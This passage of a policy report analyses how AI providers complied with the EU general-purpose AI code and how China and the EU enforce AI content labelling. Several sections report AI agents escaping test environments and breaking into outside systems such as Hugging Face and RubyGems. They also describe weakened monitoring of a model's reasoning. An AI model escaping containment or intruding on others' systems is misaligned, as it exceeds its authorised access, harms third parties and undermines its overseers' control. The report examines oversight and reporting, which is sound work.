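Meta helped to shape the code but refused to sign it. The Commission suggests that companies that have not signed compare their own measures with the code's, so Meta may still have to explain each difference.

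## What providers have done under the EU's general-purpose AI code

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which underlie the GPAI Code, applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so companies could break them for a year without risking a fine. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya, 2026) describes that year as a period of adaptation. A company that had accepted the code's norms should have followed them anyway, so its conduct during that year would be good evidence of internalisation, but most of that conduct is confidential.

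### The year without fines

Signatories send their full safety frameworks and risk assessments only to the AI Office, so outsiders can't tell how many filed them on time or whether the documents were any good. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers and saw the AI Office's supervision in this period at first hand, describes it as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That cooperation fits the Commission's promise to assume good faith, but it also means that companies and officials dealt with any problems in private.

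Providers had to publish one document, a summary of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that by August 2026 many developers had supplied only sketchy information or none. Some had also failed to answer the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

Filling in the form takes little work, but an honest answer could help authors and publishers to sue. Many companies neglected a binding duty while breaching it carried no fine and complying could be expensive. Some of the gaps may have been lawful, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Euractiv does not name the companies, so its report can't be used to tell whether signatories did better than the rest.

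Some signatories disclosed more as enforcement approached. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* on 31 July that OpenAI had set out how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code. Enforcement began two days later. Other Western developers had also updated their safety frameworks shortly before legal deadlines. OpenAI's account may well be accurate, but the company was describing its own work, and the timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement influenced the disclosure.

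### Signatories and companies that stayed out

Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to what it publishes. Mistral signed but had published no safety framework by December 2025, while Meta, which refused to sign, had published one. This does not prove that Mistral broke the code, because it may have filed a framework confidentially and the strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

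There is little other evidence for comparing signatories with non-signatories. Meta did not sign, and anything it has submitted to the AI Office is as confidential as the signatories' reports. Nobody has graded both groups against the code's measures, either before or after the code was published. The Commission could make a comparison possible without exposing trade secrets, for example by publishing the share of each group that had filed a complete risk assessment by a certain date.

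### The requests of 24 August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to correct a problem and restrict a model's access to the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office started with the mildest of these powers, sending formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies must answer these requests. If a company ignores one, the Commission can issue a second request and then impose a fine.

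The Commission has not published a list of the companies that received its questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A larger group of more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Zhang Ying's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but seems to merge the two groups.

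The copyright letters went to companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered the informal questions, so the recipients had a worse record than providers in general. At least nine of them were probably not signatories, because the Commission's list in September had only 22 names, including xAI. The rest could be any mixture of signatories and non-signatories. If the Commission published the names, it would allow the first direct comparison of how the two groups behaved under the same duty.

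The Commission had warned that companies that did not sign the code might get more requests, and the August round partly supports this. Virkkunen said some providers did not get the safety questions because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Taken literally, this means companies avoided the questions by talking to officials rather than by signing. But signing probably helps a company stay in touch, since signatories also meet the AI Office in the taskforce on applying the code.

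Mätzler infers from the questions that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, Meta gained less by refusing to sign than it may have hoped. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under the Act.

Signing the code has evidently not protected companies from closer scrutiny once officials had a specific reason for doubt. By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about how they contain and test their models. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

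The office has few people to read the replies. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and a New York Times report in September put the AI safety unit at about 40. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used, which helps determine whether the strictest duties apply to a model.

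### Which incidents OpenAI reported

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into the systems of outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. These incidents were the first serious test of whether the code's signatories would report their own failures.

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code adds deadlines, including five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had such a requirement for general-purpose AI.

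OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but it is unclear how quickly, or whether it did so before announcing the breach publicly in July. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

OpenAI deserves some credit for the notification. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials decided that the same breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, so the EU duty produced a report where California's did not. But a breach at a well-known company was likely to become public anyway, so OpenAI had less to lose by reporting it than by reporting something nobody else had noticed.

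OpenAI filed no formal report about two less conspicuous incidents, one involving a German-language website and another in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that independent researchers made the RubyGems incident public in September, about four months later. A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received an official incident report.

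OpenAI may not have broken the rule. It said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. An agent's escape may not qualify if it does no lasting damage. Industry has reasonably criticised several of the definition's terms as vague.

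Even so, a company that had internalised the purpose of incident reporting would have had little reason to wait for a definitive legal answer. According to act legal, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI seems to have reported the incident it could not plausibly call minor and withheld those it could, which is consistent with following the letter of the duty. In mid-September it disclosed further cases of its models acting unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. By then the researchers had published their findings and the Commission had warned developers to take reporting seriously.

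GovAI notes that reporting rules did not reliably reveal recent incidents, and that the public learned of them from outside researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had attacked, and the developers themselves. The EU rules also do not require an independent investigation after a report. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. Officials would have needed to ask much less if the reporting duty had worked well.

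Zhang Ying reports that Meta's Muse Spark broke into outside systems during an evaluation, as Anthropic's Claude did. This kind of failure therefore occurred both at Anthropic, which signed the code, and at Meta, which did not. Ranking the companies by their number of known incidents would be unfair, because a company that tests its agents harder or discloses more will appear to have more accidents. There is no public record of whether Meta reported its incident to the AI Office.

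### Whether the law covers testing

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the agents escaped during tests and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang Ying explains that the definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market, so the duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report incidents arguably do not begin until then. On this reading, a developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal use and have no obligations to the AI Office for it.

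Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model that was already on sale, and Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models involved as the company's flagship. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The New York Times called the breach a murky area for enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, and that description seems fair.

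The code is clearer than the Act here, because signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, this part of the code goes beyond the law and is in effect a voluntary commitment. A signatory that invoked the exemption would then be using the law to avoid a promise it made in the code. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly invoked it.

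Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said only that officials had sent requests for information and were assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any investigation, and neither company had answered Bloomberg's questions.

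MEPs want more than an investigation. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-moving technology. Other MEPs want rules on who pays when AI causes harm, which the Commission left open when it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed that gap with Benifei, including harm during testing. Lawsuits could also reveal internal documents that the code leaves confidential. According to Zhang Ying, however, Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage after the July breach and did not publicly pursue the company.

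### Commitment 8 and the duty to have a healthy risk culture

Commitment 8 of the code comes unusually close to requiring internalisation. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must promote a "healthy risk culture" and ensure that the people responsible for those risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them, which a company could hardly do sincerely while treating safety as paperwork.

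The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment's three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing how it manages its risks, owning each risk, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance that the whole arrangement works. The company must describe this division of responsibilities in its safety framework. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 contains the duty on culture.

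The first two measures are fairly easy to audit. An auditor can ask who is responsible for the risk of a cyberattack, then check that person's budget and whether they could run their own tests. This would already be progress, since many of the 2025 safety frameworks did not mention internal audit.

Culture is harder to assess. The code lists some signs of a healthy one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use. These measures are sensible, but managers who know that a regulator will read the survey have a reason to encourage positive answers. A lack of reports could mean that nothing is wrong or that staff are afraid to report problems.

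The October report does not solve this problem. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the measures, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and suggests priorities for carrying out each one. But it concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist only for that measure. It will therefore help an auditor much more with examining an organisation's chart than its culture. The audits of management systems under Responsible Care are a discouraging precedent.

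Auditors can learn more about a company's safety culture from what people did on a particular day than from a survey. Zhang Ying cites outside safety experts who found that OpenAI staff noticed abnormal communications during testing in May and let training continue. Zhang Ying sees this as evidence of a poor safety culture, which OpenAI avoided discussing in its own report on the Hugging Face breach. Staff may have had good reasons at the time to think the signals unimportant, but an auditor could still establish who saw them, whom they told, whether anyone proposed stopping the training and who decided against it. If a junior engineer raised the alarm and nobody with authority answered, that would be strong evidence about the culture.

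Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Officials who attended release meetings would see whether managers took objections seriously, but not what managers would have done in their absence, so their observations would not fully establish internalisation. A regulator can require a company to give its safety staff independence and can punish it for ignoring them. Managers may come to believe in this arrangement over time, but regulators cannot require them to.

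### The record on the four tests

The first test, whether signatories changed relative to a comparison group, has no result. Researchers have no measure of signatories' behavior before the code to compare with their behavior afterwards, and they know too little about Meta and the other companies that stayed out. Public evidence shows at most that some companies disclosed more as enforcement approached.

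Companies mostly did poorly on the second test, which is how they behave when nobody checks. Many providers left the training-data form incomplete or unpublished when they faced no fine, and OpenAI did not formally report the May incident that outsiders later uncovered. This evidence is biased because it leaves out companies that did the right thing in tests nobody heard about. The AI Office now has a tool for whistleblowers, which may eventually show that companies behaved better or worse than this evidence suggests.

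Martino Lena describes two decisions that bear on whether compliance lasts when it becomes more burdensome. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and said it would not accept any further decline in its ability to monitor reasoning. Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company.

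Neither decision necessarily broke the code, which leaves companies much discretion over how to justify a release. OpenAI also deserves some credit for being open about the weakness. But the company loosened a safeguard in practice when keeping it would have delayed a product, and its promise to go no further has not yet been tested under the same pressure. Anthropic's new commitment is stricter than its earlier conduct, so its next few releases will show whether the company keeps it.

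The fourth test concerns the staff, money and authority that companies give to safety. Measure 8.2 should make signatories record their safety staff and funding, but outsiders have no figures for comparing signatories with each other or with Meta. Authority may become easier to judge, because in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents. If the replies show that safety staff can now stop a test or a training run without asking the people in charge of the product, the incidents will have changed how the companies work as well as what their documents say.

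## Labelling AI-generated content in China and the EU

Labelling offers a rare chance to compare how companies in China and the EU comply with similar rules. Both require companies to mark AI-generated content, both consulted companies on the technical details, and their rules took effect within a year of each other. Anyone can also check for compliance by uploading an AI-generated video and seeing whether a label appears, whereas the EU's AI Office keeps companies' risk assessments confidential.

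| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Companies that generate content add them to each file's metadata | Companies that provide generative systems make all output detectable by software |
| Visible labels | Generators add them where the public could be confused | Whoever uses AI to make a deepfake adds them, except for private use |
| Platforms | Must check files and label them | No duty under the AI Act, though the Digital Services Act lists labelling as a way to reduce risk |
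| Technical detail | Mandatory national standard | Voluntary code of practice |
| Start | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for hidden marks from systems already on sale |

### China's measures and the mandatory standard

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require a company to add a visible label if its system swaps faces, imitates voices or could otherwise mislead the public. The company must also put a hidden label in the metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file. Companies have to submit material on their labelling when they file an algorithm with the CAC, so neglecting labelling could delay a product.

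China's rule requires platforms to check a video's metadata. If the metadata identifies the video as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI made the video, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it labels the video as suspected AI-generated content. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said the drafters paid considerable attention to content that reaches platforms without a label, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

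The measures also contain a large exception. A company may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it and the company keeps a record for at least six months. The measures forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously or supply tools for doing so.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (GB 45438-2025, 2025) sets out the details. Label text on an image or video must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, and a video must show the label for at least two seconds, starting with the opening frame. Audio can carry a spoken label or the letters "AI" in Morse code. The hidden label goes in a field called "AIGC", which records whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, and who made it and who distributed it.

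These rules leave companies little room for interpretation. For example, the label on a video whose shortest side is 1,080 pixels must be 54 pixels high. Akin's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* reports that an earlier TC260 guide accepted text 20 pixels high. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* argues that such a standard can matter more to a company's compliance staff than the law itself, and that regulators had recognised companies' frustration with vague rules.

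### Who shaped the Chinese standard

Officials released drafts of the measures and the standard for comment in September 2024 and ran several rounds of technical trials. The draft standard was already mandatory, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*, and it stayed mandatory in the final version, so any company that wanted a recommended standard did not get one.

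It is unclear which companies helped to write the mandatory standard. Its foreword names only the Party's cyberspace office as the body in charge. CFEII (2025), a voluntary standard from an electronics industry federation, lists 19 organisations that drafted it, including Huawei Cloud, iFlytek, Didi and the video platform Kuaishou. But that standard builds on the mandatory one and covers how a company should manage its labelling, so this list does not show who influenced the original.

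The CAC explained several choices that helped companies. It did not require hidden labels in text or digital watermarks in media files, because these were still technically difficult or could raise costs. It allowed unlabelled copies partly to meet the industry's needs, and gave companies about six months to prepare. Officials did not say which of these concessions were added after the draft, or credit any to a company's comments.

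The concession on watermarks matters most for whether labels survive. The measures encourage watermarks, which are patterns in the picture or sound itself, but do not require them. A company can comply fully by putting a hidden label in the metadata, a separate part of the file that many programs discard when they save or resize it. Taking a screenshot also removes the label.

### Article 50 and the EU transparency code

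Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make their output detectable as AI-generated but does not prescribe a method. The means they choose must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) explains that this duty applies to finished systems such as apps and websites, not to the models behind them. Open-source systems are not exempt.

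In November 2025, the Commission began work on a code of practice to supply the method (Liebermann, 2025, *European Commission Announces Work On Code Of Practice*). Independent chairs led two working groups, one on how providers should mark content and one on how users of AI should label deepfakes and some text. Participants included AI companies, developers of detection tools, civil society groups and academics. The Commission credits the code to independent experts and the participants who answered its public call, so it is hard to tell how much of the text companies wrote. But unlike the Chinese authorities, it published a list of participants.

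The final code came out in June 2026 (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 followed on 20 July, only 13 days before the duties began (DLA Piper, 2026). Signing the code appears to bring much the same advantages as signing the GPAI Code (European Commission, 2026, *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*), but companies that don't sign may have to justify their methods to several national authorities.

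The Commission's first list had more than 180 signatories, and by 18 November 2026 there were 266. These totals make the code look more widely accepted by AI companies than it is, because only 103 organisations had signed the section for providers. The rest, including the jeweller Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania, had signed only the section for organisations that use AI.

The list, which the European Commission (2026) keeps up to date, includes Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral as providers. It also includes Meta, which refused to sign the GPAI Code. Meta evidently does not reject every European code, and marking pictures is probably less burdensome than assessing systemic risks. Adobe, Midjourney, Runway, TikTok and xAI were not on the November list.

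Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. The grace period did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes, which applied from August. The maximum fines are the same as for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, but national authorities are responsible for much of the enforcement. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to Gao Ya.

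### What auditors found before the EU duties applied

In a study published in March 2025, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marks in 38% and visible deepfake labels in 8%. These figures are a baseline, not a measure of compliance, because no duty applied yet.

Platforms did little better. In October 2025 the news outlet Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own generators. The only AI videos TikTok labelled were those made with its in-app tool.

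Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a repeat of the test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. All five had promised to label AI content, and none had a new legal deadline to meet yet.

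### What auditors have found since August 2026

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran the largest audit since the duties began (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). At the end of August they collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, mostly by searching for sensitive subjects such as wars, floods and politicians. They examined 500 of them by hand, using the Commission's July guidelines to decide what counted as a deepfake.

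The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts on sensitive subjects, and platforms had labelled only 14 of them (33%). Labels were much more common on posts found by searching for words like "deepfake" or "madewithai", so platforms labelled AI content most reliably when its makers had already disclosed that it was AI-generated. The numbers per platform are small, and the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

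On 21 September the team ran a more controlled test. They prompted ten popular generators for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Three of the tools produced only one of the two, which left 17 files. The team uploaded the files to the four platforms and checked for labels a day later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59% and X 41%.

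The platforms were responsible for most of the failures. Fifteen of the 17 files contained marks that freely available tools could read, and those files accounted for 18 of the 23 missing labels. YouTube missed a video from OpenAI, for example, although in March it had labelled everything Indicator uploaded from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*.

Instagram had improved the most. It labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, after missing most such images six months earlier. Article 50 probably did not cause this directly, because it does not require platforms to label what their users upload. Meta may have been responding to the Digital Services Act, to bad publicity or to better marking of files by the generators.

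X is the only one of the four that does not require users to label AI content. It had also left the EU's disinformation code while it was still called Twitter. The other three have accepted commitments under that code on manipulative uses of AI. Together, those three labelled 69% of the uploads, compared with 41% for X. This is consistent with codes improving conduct, but an owner who leaves a code is also likely to put less effort into labelling, whether or not the code has any effect.

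Even correct labels can be hard to see. Only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, and users had to open the post's description to find the others. When the researchers downloaded their uploads again, the platforms had removed most of the original marks. Those that survived were mainly ones that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could detect. If someone downloads a labelled video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may therefore be unable to recognise it as AI-generated.

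Companies have also been slow to provide detection tools, which let the public check whether a company's AI made a picture. In August 2026, the outlet Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for these tools at 13 large companies and ran 243 tests (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Seven companies did not appear to have a public tool, and only one of the available tools recognised every image from its own company. California's law already required large providers to offer such tools, so the EU grace period does not fully excuse the gaps.

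The EU rules do not solve the problem of unreliable tools either. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 does not require companies to test their marks using a shared method or to have them independently audited. A company could install a watermark that rarely survives editing and learn of the problem only when an outsider tests it.

None of these audits measures full compliance with Article 50. They took place during the grace period, when generators already on sale did not yet have to mark their output under EU law. Repeating the September test now would be much more informative.

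### Chinese enforcement figures

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and WeChat introduced labelling features on the day the Chinese rules took effect, according to *China's top social media platforms take steps to comply* (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A year later, Beijing's internet regulator reported that 68 major companies in the city had adopted both visible and hidden labels. It counted 597 billion items labelled when generated and more than 800 million labelled during distribution, according to *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (MLex, 2026).

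These figures show that labelling is widespread, but not how often companies fail to do it. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of items that should have had a label, which nobody has published. The large difference between the two counts may be harmless, because people never publish most of what a chatbot writes for them. It could also mean that many items lose their labels before they reach a platform.

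The CAC has punished users as well. GMT8 Press reports that in a campaign on labelling short videos that began in January, platforms removed more than 520,000 videos and penalised more than 68,000 accounts under the regulator's guidance. In March the CAC instructed 12 platforms, including Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and Weibo, to make improvements. The campaign also covered unclear sources and misleading footage, so the figures include more than missing AI labels. They include only what the authorities and platforms caught, so they could rise because enforcement improved or because more people broke the rules.

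No outside researcher appears to have run an upload test on Douyin or Weibo like the ones on Instagram and YouTube. The official figures suggest that Chinese companies built labelling systems faster and on a larger scale than European rules had required by then, but they do not show that a deepfake on Douyin is more likely to be labelled than one on TikTok.

### Whether companies that helped write the rules label better

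No published study appears to have compared labelling by companies that helped draft a rule with labelling by companies that did not. But the September upload test allows a rough comparison between providers that signed the EU transparency code and other providers.

| Generator | On the EU code's provider list | Uploads that platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | 7 of 7 |
| Meta AI | Yes | 2 of 3 |
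| OpenAI | Yes | 4 of 7 |
| Grok (xAI) | No | 6 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | No | 3 of 4 |
| CapCut (ByteDance) | No | 5 of 7 |
| Runway | No | 2 of 3 |
| Adobe | No | 4 of 7 |
| Luma | No | 2 of 7 |
| Kling (Kuaishou) | No | 1 of 7 |

Platforms labelled 13 of 17 uploads from signatories' tools (76%) and 23 of 42 from the others (55%). This difference is weak evidence for the code's effect because it depends heavily on Google. Without Gemini, the signatories' share falls to 6 of 10. The labelling rates also reflect the platforms' work as much as the generators'. All three signatories put readable marks in their files, as did six of the seven others (all but Luma). Signing the code also doesn't mean a company helped draft it.

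The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that writes a technical standard for recording where a file came from, provides more direct evidence. Meta sits on its steering committee. Yet Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to be adding the group's credentials to images from its own AI site, and in September Rijsbosch and colleagues found only ordinary metadata in the image they made with Meta AI. Adobe, a leading backer of the standard, did add the credentials, as did xAI's Grok. Helping to run the group that writes a standard evidently does not ensure that a company uses it, but the tests covered too few files from each company to estimate how often this happens.

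A proper comparison is now possible in the EU, because the Commission has named the participants in the working groups and Rijsbosch and colleagues made their detection software public after their 2025 survey. Researchers could retest the same 50 image generators and compare improvement between those whose makers took part in drafting and those whose makers did not. They should examine files taken directly from the generators, so that platforms' mistakes do not affect the result, and include free versions and developer interfaces, where a missing mark is less likely to attract attention.

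The study would need to control for company size, because large companies are more likely to send people to working groups and can also afford better marking systems. It would probably also need more than 50 generators, because with 25 in each group it could easily miss a difference of less than about 40 percentage points.

In China, researchers would first need to know who helped to draft the mandatory standard. Until the authorities publish those names, the list of 19 organisations behind the voluntary standard is the best available substitute. Researchers could upload the same AI-generated videos to Kuaishou, which helped to write the voluntary standard, and to platforms that did not. They could remove the hidden metadata label from half of the videos, with the CAC's permission, since the measures forbid malicious removal. The videos that keep the label would show whether each platform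 reads the metadata, and the rest would show how hard it looks for AI content when the metadata is missing.

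## How one-party and democratic systems change what participation does

A Chinese AI company can object to a rule while officials are drafting it, but once the rule takes effect the company must comply or keep its service away from the public. Meta objected to the GPAI Code during the drafting and then declined to sign. A firm's agreement is therefore better evidence of its views in a system where it can refuse. But the freedom to refuse also lets a firm ask for concessions in return for its signature.

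### The cases side by side

The table includes Vietnam because it is a one-party state and its trial is the only case in which researchers chose the participants at random.

| | Vietnam's chemical rule | China's generative AI rules | China's 2024 pledge | White House and Seoul pledges | EU GPAI Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is invited | Firms chosen at random | Companies, lawyers and academics whom officials choose | AI developers | Developers that governments approach | Developers, civil society, academics and others |
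| Critics and the public | Comment period, which ministries often skip | Anyone may comment on the draft, within limits set by the Party | No known public consultation | No public consultation on the White House text | Took part, but developers had separate workshops |
| Who decides | Ministry | CAC and other ministries | CAICT, a ministry's think tank | Governments and companies | Independent chairs, then the Commission |
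| Refusing, suing or leaving | Firms could refuse the audit but not the rule | Firms can stay off the public market, with little help from courts | Firms may refuse, though a ministry backs the pledge | Firms may refuse or leave | Firms may refuse or leave and can challenge fines in court, but the AI Act still applies |
| Who checks | Auditors who kept their findings from regulators | CAC | CAICT asks for reports | Nobody, apart from outside researchers | AI Office |
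| After a breach | No penalty for failing the audit | Suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws | No penalty | No penalty | Fines and market restrictions under the AI Act |

The cases divide only partly by political system. China's pledge has more in common with the White House commitments than with China's own binding rules, since neither pledge carries a penalty or provides for an audit. The CAC and the Commission, however, can both restrict a product's access to the market.

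The political systems differ most clearly in what firms and critics can do about a decision they dislike. American and European regulators face courts and slow legislatures, while Chinese officials punished technology companies between 2020 and 2022 at a speed that the legal scholar Angela Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls unprecedented. European campaigners could also investigate how the GPAI Code was drafted and publish what they found, whereas much of what outsiders know about Chinese drafting comes from advisers who chose to talk to Sheehan.

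The European Commission needed well-known companies to sign its code, which gave it a reason to weaken the text. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does not need signatures, so companies have less to bargain with, but their compliance is also poor evidence that they agree with the rules.

### Information and acceptance

*Authoritarian Deliberation* (He and Warren, 2011) argues that a government can gain from asking for comments even if it does not face competitive elections. Discussion helps officials find out what people know and want, and makes decisions easier to accept, while the Party keeps the power to decide.

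The part about information fits the Chinese AI rules well. The April 2023 draft required accuracy that no developer could guarantee, and officials removed the requirement after people who understood the technology pointed this out. But democratic regulators need the same kind of help, so this benefit does not distinguish the two systems.

There is less evidence about acceptance. In *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), Rory Truex told randomly chosen Chinese internet users about the national legislature's online public comment system. Only those who were less educated and had little political access became more satisfied with the government and thought it more responsive. The Vietnamese result is similar in that most of the consulted firms were small and had no part in ordinary back-room lobbying.

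If the same pattern holds in AI, consultation should do most to win over start-ups that have never met a regulator, and less to win over Baidu or Tencent, which have other ways to reach officials. No published study appears to have tested this by asking Chinese AI companies what they think of the CAC before and after a consultation.

Officials in the two systems may also receive different kinds of information. Meng, Pan and Yang (2017), in *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation*, surveyed 1,377 provincial and city leaders in China. The leaders were usually as willing to use suggestions from the internet as those from official channels, but they discounted online suggestions if they thought citizens were hostile to the state. Companies in China therefore have good reason to sound loyal, as Tencent did in its report on deep synthesis, and to avoid criticising the political aim behind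 a test. In Europe, by contrast, Meta could openly attack the GPAI Code and still sell its products.

### Support for growth

Zhang attributes the concessions in China's 2023 measures to the state's own interests. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argued that a law can change behaviour even without punishment, by giving people information and helping them coordinate. In her view, the measures give the Chinese public little protection, and their main effect was to signal to companies, investors and local governments that the state wanted AI to grow, which those groups had reason to doubt after the crackdown of 2020 to 2022.

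The Chinese state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict regulation would hurt its own interests. Zhang adds that a weak economy and American limits on chip exports made officials even more reluctant to slow the industry. She warns that this leniency could let regulation lag behind the technology until an accident happens.

The changes between the April and July texts fit her account, since officials relaxed the duties that would have burdened developers most. A later addition to China's Cybersecurity Law also fits it. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the new Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention, but sets no detailed duties for companies.

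Zhang's account fits other parts of Chinese regulation less well. She notes that in 2023 China was the only country to require a licence before a company launched a generative AI service, and that Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Since she wrote in 2024, officials have banned virtual partners for minors and made labelling standards mandatory. Chinese rules have been lenient mainly where strict rules would slow down developers, and much less lenient on political content or children.

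If Zhang is right that the government wanted growth, it might have made the 2023 concessions anyway, so they are weaker evidence of industry influence than they seem.

### Companies and social pressure in China

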